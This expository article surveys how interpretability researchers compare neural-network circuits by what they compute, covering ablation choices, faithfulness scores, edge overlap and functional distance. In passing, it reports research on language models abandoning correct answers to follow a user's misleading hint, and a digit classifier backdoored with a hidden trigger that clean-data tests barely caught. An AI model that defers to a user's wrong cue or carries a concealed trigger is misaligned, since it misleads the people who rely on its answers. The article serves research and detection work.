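# Comparing neural circuits by what they compute: functional distances, random features and kernels

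## Circuits, weights and functions

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, called weights, whose values are set during training. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained model arrives at its outputs by studying those weights and the numbers that pass through the network. Researchers often trace a task to a small part of the network, called a circuit, and eventually want to know whether two circuits do the same thing. Comparing their weights directly gives wrong answers even for networks with five weights, so much of the work on comparing circuits looks instead at the functions they compute, meaning which outputs they return for which inputs.

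### From layers to circuits

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) describes a network as a chain of functions, one per layer, each of which takes the previous layer's list of numbers and returns a new list. In a basic layer, each unit (or neuron) multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ to the sum. A common choice for σ is ReLU, which returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The result is the unit's activation, which varies with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

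A language model's tokeniser splits text into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The model then returns a probability for each token in its vocabulary being the next one. Its last layer produces a raw score, called a logit, for each of these tokens. The softmax function converts the logits z into probabilities by dividing each e^zᵢ by the sum of e^zⱼ over the whole vocabulary. Adding the same constant to every logit does not change the probabilities.

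Most current language models are transformers, whose main components are attention heads and MLP blocks. Attention heads move information from one token position to another. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) write an MLP block as W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out, which is one layer of neurons followed by a weighted sum of their activations. Heads and MLP blocks add their outputs to a shared running vector, the residual stream, which later components take as input. We can therefore draw the model as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge wherever one component's output feeds another.

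A circuit is a part of such a graph. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) defined it as a computational subgraph made up of a set of features, which are often single neurons, and the weighted edges between them. In an image classifier, for instance, they found a car detector that combines windows at the top of its field with wheels at the bottom. For language models, the nodes are usually whole heads and MLP blocks, and the definition has become more operational. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) use the word for a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on a task. They concede that the circuit found depends on the method, since changing the graph, the rule for selecting edges or the score can yield a different circuit.

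The usual test of the claim is ablation, which replaces a component's activation with zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on another input. This removes what the component contributes on the current input. If performance drops, the component mattered. If ablating everything outside the circuit preserves performance, the circuit is sufficient, and the share of performance that remains is its faithfulness. Makou and colleagues point out that the choice of replacement value can change which circuit a search recovers.

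Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) applied this procedure to misleading hints in *Many Biases, One Circuit*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a cue such as "I think the answer is B", where B is wrong, and collected the cases where the cue changed a correct answer to B. They then replaced the outputs of eight attention heads at the last token with the outputs from the same question without the cue. In three models this restored the correct answer in 69% to 92% of held-out cases, while random sets of eight heads restored at most 8%. But a circuit that beats random sets by a wide margin may still not be specific to the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole components overlap heavily across tasks, so a damaging ablation may have disrupted components the model uses for nearly everything.

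### Reasons to compare circuits

Interpretability methods often replace part of a network with something simpler. One reason to compare circuits by what they compute is to check that the replacement still does what the original did. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) warn that a simplified version can reproduce a model's activations almost perfectly using approximate heuristics, and so contain a different algorithm from the one it was supposed to expose.

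Comparison also lets researchers follow a mechanism through training. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training; the Pythia family of language models has 154 for each model size. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) compares when attention circuits for one fixed capability appear in models with different architectures and training texts.

A related use is to find out what fine-tuning, the further training of a finished base model, has changed. Gupta and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning builds the heads behind cue-following. They copied the base model's query and output weights for those heads into the fine-tuned model, and its tendency to follow cues barely changed. Yet fine-tuning a base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a cue, was enough to make it follow cues in chat format. A copied head still takes its input from the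 other layers of the model that receives it, so the experiment rules out only the copied weights as the cause. It still shows that two models can behave differently because of weights outside the components that carry out the behaviour.

The most ambitious reason to compare circuits is to learn whether separately trained models solve a task in the same way. Olah and colleagues proposed the universality hypothesis, which claims that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". They had found detectors for curves, and for boundaries between coarse and fine texture, in several image classifiers, but called this evidence anecdotal. They also noted that correlated activations would not be enough to confirm the hypothesis, because a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies would fire on many of the same pictures. If universality holds strongly, researchers could compile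 something like a periodic table of features and reuse it across models. If it mostly fails, they would have to study a few important models one at a time.

The evidence since then is mixed, partly because "alike" has several meanings. Gurnee and colleagues separate four: the same input-output behaviour, the same computational steps, the same information in the representations, and the same specialised components. They found little universality in the last sense. They compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting weights, correlating neurons over 100 million tokens, and found that only 1% to 5% of neurons had a clear counterpart in the others. This was despite the models sharing an architecture and training data, which are about the most favourable conditions for finding matches. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports a similar result for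 attention heads, using a task where the model must complete a sentence with the right one of two names. Three models with about a billion active or total parameters all performed it almost perfectly, but the type of head that mattered most was different in each.

It is harder to judge whether networks use the same computational steps. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) found that small networks trained on group operations (a family that includes addition on a clock face) all used variants of one algorithm, but different networks implemented it with different representations. In the same year, Zhong and colleagues reported two distinct circuits for clock-face addition. Both place the numbers on a circle, but the "Clock" circuit then adds their angles, while the "Pizza" circuit adds the points as vectors. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken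 and colleagues re-examined the released models by looking at groups of first-layer neurons together. They found that the supposed Clock network had the same flat, disc-shaped geometry as the Pizza network, and concluded that the Clock circuit is possible in theory but does not arise in practice. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also argues for a single algorithm, but it defines "algorithm" as a strategy of the whole network, whereas earlier work meant the local computation of one circuit. Some of the disagreement is therefore about the level at which to compare networks.

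### Why weights mislead

A network with one hidden layer and no biases computes W₂σ(W₁x). Swapping two hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the output unchanged because it only reorders the terms in a sum over hidden units. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) gives the general argument, in which PW₁ replaces W₁ and W₂Pᵀ replaces W₂ for any permutation matrix P. Because σ acts on each unit separately, σ(PW₁x) = Pσ(W₁x), so W₂Pᵀσ(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀPσ(W₁x) = W₂σ(W₁x). A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 possible orderings, and nothing makes two training runs settle on the same one.

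Rescaling a unit can also leave the network's function unchanged. With ReLU, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number α multiplies its activation by α, and dividing its outgoing weights by α cancels the effect. This works only if the activation function σ satisfies σ(αz) = ασ(z). *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that it fails for smooth S-shaped functions such as tanh, whereas permutation works for any function applied unit by unit. Attention heads allow a larger set of changes. A head computes how strongly one token attends to another using the product of two matrices, the query and key weights. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) show in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* that one matrix can absorb any invertible matrix and the other its inverse without changing the product, so infinitely many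 pairs of query and key weights give the same head.

A very small case makes the damage visible. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues work with bilinear layers, whose units multiply two weighted sums of the input. One such unit computes D·(L·x)(R·x), where L and R are lists of weights and D scales the result. Here are three ways to build the function x₁·x₂ from units of this kind:

| Network | D | L | R | What it computes |
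|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | x₁·x₂ |
| B | 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | x₂·x₁ |
| C, first unit | 1/4 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (x₁ + x₂)²/4 |
| C, second unit | −1/4 | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | −(x₁ − x₂)²/4 |

The two units of C add up to ((x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²)/4, which simplifies to x₁·x₂. On the input (3, 2), all three networks return 6.

The standard way to compare the two networks' weights is cosine similarity, which treats each network's weights as one vector and divides the dot product of the two vectors by the product of their lengths. Vectors with the same direction score 1 and perpendicular ones score 0. A becomes (1, 1, 0, 0, 1) and B becomes (1, 0, 1, 1, 0). Only the first entry overlaps and each vector has length √3, so the similarity is 1/3. Flipping the signs of both L and R in A also leaves the output unchanged, but the similarity to the original A is −1/3. A unit with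 D = 1 and L = R = (1, 0) computes a different function, x₁², yet scores 2/3 against A, higher than both networks that compute the same function as A.

The score is undefined for A and C because A has five weights and C has ten. Padding A with a second unit whose weights are all zero gives a score of about 0.46 if that unit comes second, but about −0.05 if it comes first. Searching for the best reordering or rescaling would not help either, since the two networks compute the product by different arithmetic and no such change converts the padded A into C.

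### Weights, activations and functions

Of the three things to compare, weights are the most complete, because they determine everything the network does. But comparing weights directly does not show which differences affect the output, and comparing lists of edges has the same problem. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, using common tokens for some and rare tokens for others. The circuits had different edges, but the edges found with one kind of token also worked for the others, and the tests gave no reliable evidence that the circuits computed different things. For bilinear networks and related architectures, a method called tensor similarity uses the weights to calculate how similar the functions are, but it does not work for ordinary architectures.

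Internal activations record what happens on actual inputs, but they also depend on how a network is built. On the input (3, 2), for example, the single unit of A gives 6 before scaling by D, while the two units of C give 25 and 1. Measures of activation similarity therefore ignore some transformations, such as reordering or rotation. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that two training runs learn the same features up to a rotation, which would make their activations match after alignment even where their weights do not. Which transformations to ignore is a matter of judgement. Klabunde and colleagues recount the objection that if every invertible linear transformation is ignored, any two sets of activations of full rank count as equivalent when there are more neurons than inputs. Comparing activations also leaves out what later layers do with them, so similar activations can still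 lead to different outputs.

Despite these differences, A, B and C compute the same input-output function, so the functional distance between them, the expected difference in their outputs over some distribution of inputs, is zero. This comparison ignores how a network gets its answer, which differs between A and C. In practice it also ignores any input that nobody tested. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a classifier of digit images with a backdoor, so that a small black diamond in the corner made it answer "9". The backdoor worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on clean test images remained at 81%, and comparing outputs on clean images barely detected the change. Comparing functions also requires that both networks accept the same inputs and that their outputs correspond entry for entry. Two language models with different tokenisers meet neither condition.

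## Deciding what function a circuit computes

Networks A, B and C were complete, so each had one output for every input. A circuit is only part of a network, so it has no defined function until a researcher decides where its input enters, where to read its output, what to substitute for the missing parts, and whether to cut whole components or single connections. Studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether a task has one circuit or many, and much of this apparent disagreement comes from these decisions.

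Suppose a model takes a number x and has two components. Component P doubles x. Component Q reads both x and P's output and adds them, which gives 3x. The model returns the sum of P and Q, which is 5x. Now take a circuit that keeps every connection except the one from P to Q:

| How we run the circuit | Function | Output for x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, for comparison | 5x | 15 |
| Q receives zero from P | 3x | 9 |
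| Q receives P's average value, here 4 | 3x + 4 | 13 |
| Q receives P's value on another input x′ | 3x + 2x′ | 11 if x′ = 1 |
| P keeps all its outgoing connections | 5x | 15 |
| Q receives zero, and we read only Q | x | 3 |
| Q receives zero, and we supply P's output a ourselves | a + x | 9 if a = 6 |

The weights and the list of chosen connections are the same in every row after the first.

### Where the input enters

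Most circuit studies use text as the input. A circuit that starts at a later layer, such as layer 10 of a language model, takes activations instead, and it accepts vectors that no text would produce at that layer. Similarly, the function a + x accepts any pair of numbers, such as a = 5 and x = 1, although the full model only produces pairs in which a is twice x. Two circuits that start at layer 10 could therefore agree on all text and still give different outputs for vectors that no text produces.

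The starting point also determines how much of the task is left to do. In the copying task used by Makou and colleagues, the model sees five tokens, a target token, ten distractors and then the same five tokens again, and must produce the target. They took two prompts with different targets and replaced the residual stream at the last token of one with that of the other. When they did this at layers 0 to 2, the model never switched to the other prompt's target. At the most effective layer, which was late in the network, models with at least 160 million parameters switched in 92% to 98% of cases. A function that starts from the last token's activations at layer 2 therefore lacks the information it needs to give the answer, while one that starts near the top receives an answer that is already almost computed.

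### Where to read the output

The most complete measure of a circuit's output is the full list of logits, or the probabilities they produce. Many studies instead use a logit difference, which is the right answer's logit minus that of a chosen wrong answer. Two circuits can both have a difference of 3 when one has logits of 5 and 2 and the other has 9 and 6, and they may give different logits to every other token. Accuracy retains even less information, since it records only whether the right answer scored highest.

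The outputs a circuit is required to match affect which circuit a search finds. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* using indirect object identification (IOI), where a model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and should continue with "Mary". They ran Edge Pruning, a search method, from several random starting points and measured edge overlap, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. When the search had to match the full model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, the least similar pair of circuits had an overlap of 34%. When it only had to get the name right, the lowest overlap fell to 6.4%. The circuits also shrank from about 500 edges to 320, with slightly higher accuracy. Chen and colleagues suggest that matching the whole vocabulary forces the search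 to keep edges that have little to do with choosing between the names.

We can also read a circuit's output inside the model. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) introduces ACC++, a method that examines how strongly an attention head attends from one token to another. It removes contributions from earlier components, starting with the most influential, until that attention falls below a threshold, then repeats the procedure for the heads further back. The resulting circuit explains why the heads attend where they do, but the method doesn't require it to reproduce the model's answer when run alone.

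### What replaces the rest of the network

With zero or mean ablation, the circuit's output depends on a single input. Resample ablation takes the replacement values from a second prompt, so the output depends on two inputs, as in 3x + 2x′. Averaging this function over many values of x′ gives 3x + 4, the same result as mean ablation, but only because the example is linear. In a nonlinear network, averaging over x′ and mean ablation generally give different results.

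The choice of second prompt can account for much of a circuit's measured accuracy. Makou and colleagues made theirs by replacing only the final five tokens of the copying prompt with random ones. Connections outside the circuit therefore still carried normal information about the earlier tokens, including the target, and the circuit only had to supply what changed between the two prompts. With this second prompt, the circuit's accuracy averaged between 0.42 and 0.96, depending on the model, compared with 0.14 to 0.68 with mean ablation. With zero ablation, accuracy in the larger models fell close to chance.

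A search under zero ablation has to compensate for this. ACDC removes edges one at a time as long as the output changes by less than a threshold. Chen and colleagues ran it on IOI with two kinds of ablation and the same threshold. Resampling left an average of 353 edges with 91% accuracy, and zero ablation left 2,195 with 88%. They use a separate word, "sheaf", for a subgraph that can do the task with everything else set to zero. Few published circuits have had to meet that standard, so comparing circuits from two studies may mean comparing two different requirements.

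### Whole components or single connections

If a search selects only one of a component's outgoing edges, as it may, edge-level evaluation keeps only that edge. Component-level evaluation keeps all the component's outgoing edges, which is how the example above returned to 5x even though the circuit had lost a connection.

Makou and colleagues measured how much this matters by taking the edges that appeared in their circuits for every set of inputs. These shared edges had an accuracy of 0.12 to 0.62 when evaluated at edge level and 0.51 to 0.99 when evaluated at component level. The gap was largest, at 0.85, in the biggest model, Pythia-1.4b. Most studies use component-level evaluation, which is a reasonable way to test which components matter, but a high score is little evidence that the particular edges in the diagram are enough.

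### Faithfulness

Once the function is fixed, the usual way to judge it is by its faithfulness. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, define it as

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where m is the average logit difference, C is the circuit, G is the full model and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. If the full model scores 3.0, the ablated model 0.2 and the circuit 2.6, then faithfulness is 2.4/2.8, or 0.86. A circuit can score above 1 if it outperforms the full model, and below 0 if it does worse than the ablated one. The baseline matters too. If a gentler form of ablation left the empty model at 2.0, the same circuit would score only 0.6/1.0, or 0.6.

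Definitions vary between papers. Makou and colleagues define the term as an average KL divergence, which measures how far the circuit's probabilities are from the full model's, so a lower value is better.

Two circuits with equal faithfulness can compute different functions. Suppose one circuit has logit differences of 4.0 and 1.2 on two prompts, and another has 1.2 and 4.0. Both average 2.6 and so have a faithfulness of 0.86, but they differ by 2.8 on each prompt. The formula compares each circuit's average with the model's average, not the two circuits with each other on the same input.

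In the models with at least 160 million parameters, Makou and colleagues found that one circuit in a pair was right and the other wrong on 7% to 22% of examples, even where their average accuracies were close. Pairs found on different kinds of input agreed slightly more often than pairs found on the same kind. The disagreement therefore looks like noise from the search, but it is still a difference between the functions the circuits compute.

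### Running a circuit on another task

Cross-task faithfulness measures how well a circuit found on one task, or on one set of prompts, performs on another. It tests behaviour, whereas edge overlap compares only lists of connections, so the two measures can easily disagree. For example, a 400-edge circuit that contains all 100 edges of a smaller circuit has an overlap with it of only 0.25. Overlap is also symmetric, so it cannot show that one circuit handles both tasks while the other handles only its own.

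Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) describe such a case in *Induction Meets Biology*. They had ESM-3, a model trained on protein sequences, fill in a hidden amino acid inside a segment that occurs twice. The two copies were identical in two versions of the task, one using random sequences and the other natural proteins. In a third version, also using natural proteins, the copies differed by substitutions. The circuits for identical copies needed about 14% of the model's components to reach a faithfulness of 85%, and the circuit for altered copies about 17%. The circuit for altered copies scored above 1.0 on both of the other versions, where 1.0 is the score of each version's own circuit. The circuits for identical copies did not fully recover performance on altered ones. Pomerants and colleagues conclude that a common mechanism handles all three versions and that altered copies require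 something extra.

### Different edges, similar behaviour

To compare common and rare tokens, Makou and colleagues ran ACDC three times in every model on each of four token-frequency bands and a mixed control. Overlap between circuits from different bands averaged 0.76 in the smallest model and 0.37 in the largest. Overlap between repeated runs on the same band was only 0.013 to 0.032 higher.

They then took the edges that appeared in only one band's circuit, added them to the edges shared by all the circuits, and measured the gain in accuracy. In Pythia-1.4b, these edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and by 0.733 on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the original band. Edges present in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all the circuits' accuracy in every model but the smallest.

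A negative result like this is informative only if the test could have given a positive one. To check this, the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from a memorised table after another. In six of these models, separate ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. For these models, the same procedure gave an overlap of 0.21 between the rules, compared with 0.79 between repeated runs on one rule. The edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

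I would not say the frequency-band circuits compute the same function, though. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits found on rarer tokens had 92% accuracy on more common ones, while circuits found on more common tokens had only 72% accuracy on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to size, since the circuits for rarer tokens kept more edges. On a second task, subject–verb agreement, the gap reversed in four of the five models. The evidence counts against a separate mechanism for rare tokens, but the extracted circuits still differ in what they can do.

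Chen and colleagues looked for much larger differences by searching GPT-2 for one IOI circuit, then searching again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both chose the right name every time under zero ablation. They shared only 96 edges (an overlap of 4.1%), about twice the 46 or so expected from two random selections of those sizes. Twenty circuits found with the penalty had only 11 edges common to all of them, and twenty found without it had 20.

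They take this as evidence that no single circuit is responsible for the task. But the 11 common edges, run alone, chose the right name more than 90% of the time, and just three of them did so 86.7% of the time. Removing those three from the discovered circuits reduced average accuracy to 52.3%, close to chance, and a search that excluded them found no circuit with accuracy above 80%. Edge overlap gives every edge the same weight, so it can be close to zero even when a few shared edges account for most of the accuracy.

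Chen and colleagues reply that the three edges stop being necessary if one splits the task by sentence template, because they found good circuits without those edges for each template. But the templates differ in whether the right name comes first or second, so a circuit that handles only one template could succeed by always choosing the same position. Splitting the task has made it easier, and the new circuits may compute something simpler than the old ones.

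The three-edge circuit also shows how little computation a choice between two names can require. Its edges run from the input to the first MLP block, from there to an attention head in layer 10, and from that head to the output. The edge into the head affects only what the head copies, not where it attends, so the head cannot favour one position over another. It presumably tells the names apart because the wrong one appears twice in the sentence. This is enough to rank the two names but falls far short of reproducing GPT-2's predictions.

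These choices explain much of the gap between an overlap of 4.1% and one of 0.37 to 0.76. Chen and colleagues penalised overlap, used zero ablation and looked only at which of two names was more likely. Makou and colleagues did not penalise overlap, used resampling and had ACDC match the model's whole probability distribution. The Edge Pruning experiment suggests that the choice of output alone explains a good part of the gap, because overlap fell from 34% to 6.4% when only the training target changed.

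### Within one task and across several

Rai and colleagues began with addition and entity binding (identifying which object is in which box), two tasks that they had reason to think used different circuits. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding, while the entity-binding circuit had 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. They then ran the search on an equal mixture of both tasks and got one circuit, with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Of its edges, 28% appeared in both of the original circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. A circuit can therefore score high on a dataset even if it is really two circuits side by side.

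The same thing might happen inside what researchers call a single task. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks by changing the syntax, the complexity or the subject matter, found a circuit for each variant, and tested 136 pairs across three models. They counted a transfer as a failure when the borrowed circuit fell short of the variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise would explain:

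| Transfer between variants | Pairs | Median edge overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Works in both directions | 43 | 0.54 |
| Works in one direction | 86 | 0.55 |
| Fails in both directions | 7 | 0.45 |

Overlap is slightly lower when transfer fails in both directions, but it does not distinguish pairs that transfer in both directions from pairs that transfer in only one. Entity binding supplied 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. All nine pairs for sequence completion, the task closest to the copying task of Makou and colleagues, transferred in both directions.

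Faithfulness dropped most when the question asked about a different object. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth object. Circuits transferred much better between common and rare tokens. Changing token frequency leaves the structure of the prompt alone, whereas changing the object's position may require the model to look up the answer differently.

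The choice of output metric probably contributes as well. With the earlier logit differences of 3.0 for the full model and 0.2 for the ablated one, a faithfulness of 0.27 corresponds to an average logit difference of about 0.96. The circuit would still favour the right answer on average, so it might succeed when judged by accuracy even though it fails when judged by logit difference.

A different problem is that a circuit found for one task may not be specific to that task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* studies five models on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions. It identifies the most important 10% of components for each of 1,000 examples per task, and defines the task's circuit as the components that were selected in at least half of the examples. These circuits were consistent within a task. In the median case, 88.6% of the components selected for an example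 belonged to the task's circuit. However, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did.

Repeating the procedure with individual MLP neurons reversed the result. Only 3.9% of the neurons selected for an example belonged to the task's circuit, but ablating that circuit damaged its own task by 29.4 points more than ablating another task's circuit did. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, so a search over whole components can select the same block for tasks that use different neurons within it. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components common to all six circuits were MLP blocks. The search method also strongly affected which components were selected. Component circuits for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56 when found by the same method, but circuits found for the same task by two different methods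 had an overlap of only 0.23.

This can be consistent with the finding that the addition circuit is useless for entity binding, because the two studies ran different functions. Rai and colleagues kept a circuit of selected edges and ablated the rest of the model, which tests whether the circuit is sufficient. The specificity experiment ablated the circuit and kept the rest, which tests whether the circuit is necessary. An early MLP block may be necessary for both addition and entity binding without being sufficient for either. Two circuits can therefore share many components, and removing either can impair performance on both tasks, even if neither circuit can perform the other's task when run alone.

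Circuits with the same components can pass different signals between them, which a diagram of heads and MLP blocks would not show. ACC++ records both the connection between two components and the direction in activation space along which one influences the other. Franco and colleagues applied it to IOI and found that GPT-2's circuits fell into groups according to the order of the names, and that the same heads received different signals in different groups. In Pythia-160M, the groups followed smaller changes in wording. When they translated the task into other languages, the models reused many of the same components, but the signals were often specific to the language.

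## Measuring the expected difference in outputs

Once two circuits have well-defined functions, the most direct way to compare them is to run both on the same inputs and average the differences between their outputs. This requires only two forward passes (runs of a network from input to output) per input. But the result depends heavily on which inputs we choose and how we score the differences, and a large disagreement on a rare input can have little effect on the average.

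### Distance between functions

Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and Regularizing Networks in Function Space*, treat functions much as geometry treats vectors. If f and g are two functions and x is an input drawn from the chosen distribution, their inner product is

⟨f, g⟩ = E[f(x)·g(x)]

where E means the average over the distribution, and the dot multiplies the two lists of outputs entry by entry and adds the products. The squared length of f is ‖f‖² = ⟨f, f⟩. The squared distance between f and g is then

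‖f − g‖² = E[‖f(x) − g(x)‖²] = ‖f‖² + ‖g‖² − 2⟨f, g⟩

and their cosine similarity is ⟨f, g⟩ / (‖f‖ ‖g‖), which runs from −1 to 1. This is the formula used earlier on lists of weights, now applied to outputs.

The two equally faithful circuits from earlier were compared on a pair of prompts. The first had logit differences of 4.0 and 1.2, and the second had 1.2 and 4.0. If the prompts are equally likely, the squared distance between the circuits is 2.8², or 7.84. Each has a squared length of 8.72 and their inner product is 4.8, so the cosine similarity is about 0.55.

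A squared difference is never negative, so its average can be zero only if the two functions agree with probability 1, which is called agreement almost everywhere. For a finite set of prompts, they must agree on every prompt that has a chance of being drawn. For continuous inputs, they could still differ on a set with probability zero, such as a single point. In both cases, functions at distance zero can differ by any amount on inputs outside the distribution.

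Zero distance also doesn't imply equal weights. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Metric Topology of Deep Learning for Data Classification*, point out that a distance between functions is therefore not a true metric on networks, since a metric allows zero distance only between a thing and itself. They solve this by grouping all networks at zero distance from one another and treating each group as a single point.

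In continual learning, where a network learns tasks one after another, the distance measures how much the network forgets. Suppose a network fits task A perfectly and then trains on task B. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) shows that the network's loss on A rises by exactly half the squared distance between its old and new functions, measured on A's data. The loss on A therefore doesn't change if the two functions agree on that data, however much they differ elsewhere.

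### The distribution decides the answer

Take f = x₁·x₂, the function of networks A, B and C, and g = x₁². If the data always has x₁ = x₂, the functions are identical and the distance is zero. If x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal variables (mean 0, variance 1), we can expand the squared difference:

(x₁x₂ − x₁²)² = x₁²x₂² − 2x₁³x₂ + x₁⁴

The three terms average 1, 0 and 3, so the squared distance is 4. More generally, if the two normal inputs have a correlation of ρ, the squared distance is 2(1 − ρ)(2 − ρ):

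| Correlation between x₁ and x₂ | Squared distance | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (always equal) | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.71 |
| 0 (independent) | 4 | 0 |
| −1 (always opposite) | 12 | −1 |

Neither function changes from row to row. Someone who tested the functions only on data with a correlation of 0.9 could reasonably conclude that they were almost the same, and would be right about that data.

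The choice of distribution has a smaller effect in an example by Wu and colleagues. They took three tiny classifiers, each with six parameters, and calculated how often each pair classified points in the plane differently. The two classifiers with the most similar weights, 0.283 apart, disagreed on 85% of points drawn from a bell-shaped distribution and 91% of points drawn uniformly from the same square. Another pair, with weights 3.959 apart, disagreed on 14% and 8%. Switching from the bell-shaped to the uniform distribution cut the second pair's disagreement rate by about 40% but did not change which pair disagreed less.

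Benjamin and colleagues average over real data rather than all possible inputs, most of which would be meaningless noise to an image classifier. For a circuit, the equivalent is usually to average over the task's prompts. This is sensible if the claim concerns only the task, but narrow prompts can make different circuits look alike, as the data with x₁ = x₂ did.

The choice of data also affects which circuit a search finds. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that this dependence is strong and that circuits often fail on data from elsewhere. For instance, an image model's circuit for "African crocodile" can include neurons that respond to birds. The paper's method keeps only components that provably stay in the circuit under a limited number of edits to the dataset. This makes the circuit more stable, but anyone comparing it with another still has to choose the inputs for the comparison.

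### Estimating the distance from a sample

We can rarely average over every possible input, so we estimate the distance from a sample:

1. Draw N inputs independently from the chosen distribution.
2. Run both circuits on each input. If the ablation takes values from a second prompt, use the same second prompt for both.
3. Calculate the squared difference dᵢ between the two outputs on each input.
4. Average the dᵢ to get the estimated squared distance.
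5. Calculate the standard deviation s of the dᵢ, and report the average ± 1.96·s/√N as an approximate 95% confidence interval.

Because the error is proportional to 1/√N, halving it takes four times as many inputs. The error also depends on how much the squared difference varies from one input to the next, but not on the number of possible inputs, so a sample can be small compared with the space it comes from.

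Benjamin and colleagues tested the estimator on a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They measured distances between versions of the network saved at different points in training, and checked how the estimates converged as they added validation images. A few hundred images were generally enough to bring the error down to a few percent. Between successive training updates, the spread of the squared differences grew in proportion to the distance, so a fixed number of images gave a similar percentage error throughout training. Estimates of the distance from the untrained network were noisier early in training and needed more images.

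Their outputs were probabilities, though, so no single image could contribute more than 2 to the average, whereas logits have no such limit. With f = x₁·x₂ and g = x₁² on independent normal inputs, the squared difference has an average of 4 and a standard deviation of about 13.7, because a few large inputs contribute much of the total. A sample of 10,000 inputs gives a margin of error of about ±0.27, and getting within 5% of the true value takes about 18,000. The confidence interval is a better guide to sample size than the rule of thumb, though a few hundred inputs may be enough for two circuits.

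The interval also assumes independent inputs. A thousand prompts made from ten sentences by changing one name in each contain much less information than a thousand unrelated prompts, so the formula will give too narrow an interval.

### What counts as a small distance

To tell whether a squared distance of 0.3 between two circuits is large or small, we need to compare it with the squared distances between circuits we expect to be alike and between circuits we expect to be unrelated.

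One baseline for a functional distance is the distance between two training runs that differ only in their random seed. Benjamin and colleagues trained a network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images from three random starting points. The weights of the three versions started far apart and moved further apart, while their functions started close together, followed almost the same path at first, and separated later in training. All three fitted the training images perfectly and had about 50% accuracy on new ones. Networks with the same training recipe and the same accuracy can therefore still compute noticeably different functions. If circuits from two differently trained models are no further apart than circuits from two seeds, the distance is not evidence that the difference in training mattered. Repeating the circuit search on the same data gives a similar baseline within a single model.

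Random circuits of equal size mark the other end of the scale. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) defines faithfulness as the average absolute or squared difference between the circuit's score and the full model's, so the squared version is a functional distance. It then uses a statistical test to check whether a published circuit is closer to the model than a chosen share of randomly drawn circuits.

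This test can be easy to pass, because a small random selection of components will probably do nothing useful. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) made it harder by using larger random circuits. Its circuit for choosing between two names (the IOI task) contained 0.4% of the model's nodes, yet was more faithful than 80% of random circuits containing up to about 60% of the nodes.

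Shi and colleagues also used a stricter test, in which the circuit and the model should each outscore the other on about half of the inputs. Two hard-coded circuits from earlier research passed, while all four circuits discovered in trained transformers failed. But the test measures only how often one function scores higher, not by how much. The two circuits with logit differences of 4.0 and 1.2 would pass it against each other even though their squared distance is 7.84, because each scores higher on one prompt.

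### Choosing how to compare two outputs

So far, "difference" has meant squared difference. For language model logits, this is a problem because adding a constant to all of them increases the distance but leaves the probabilities unchanged. Subtracting each output's average logit first removes this shift, as does using the difference between two tokens' logits as the output.

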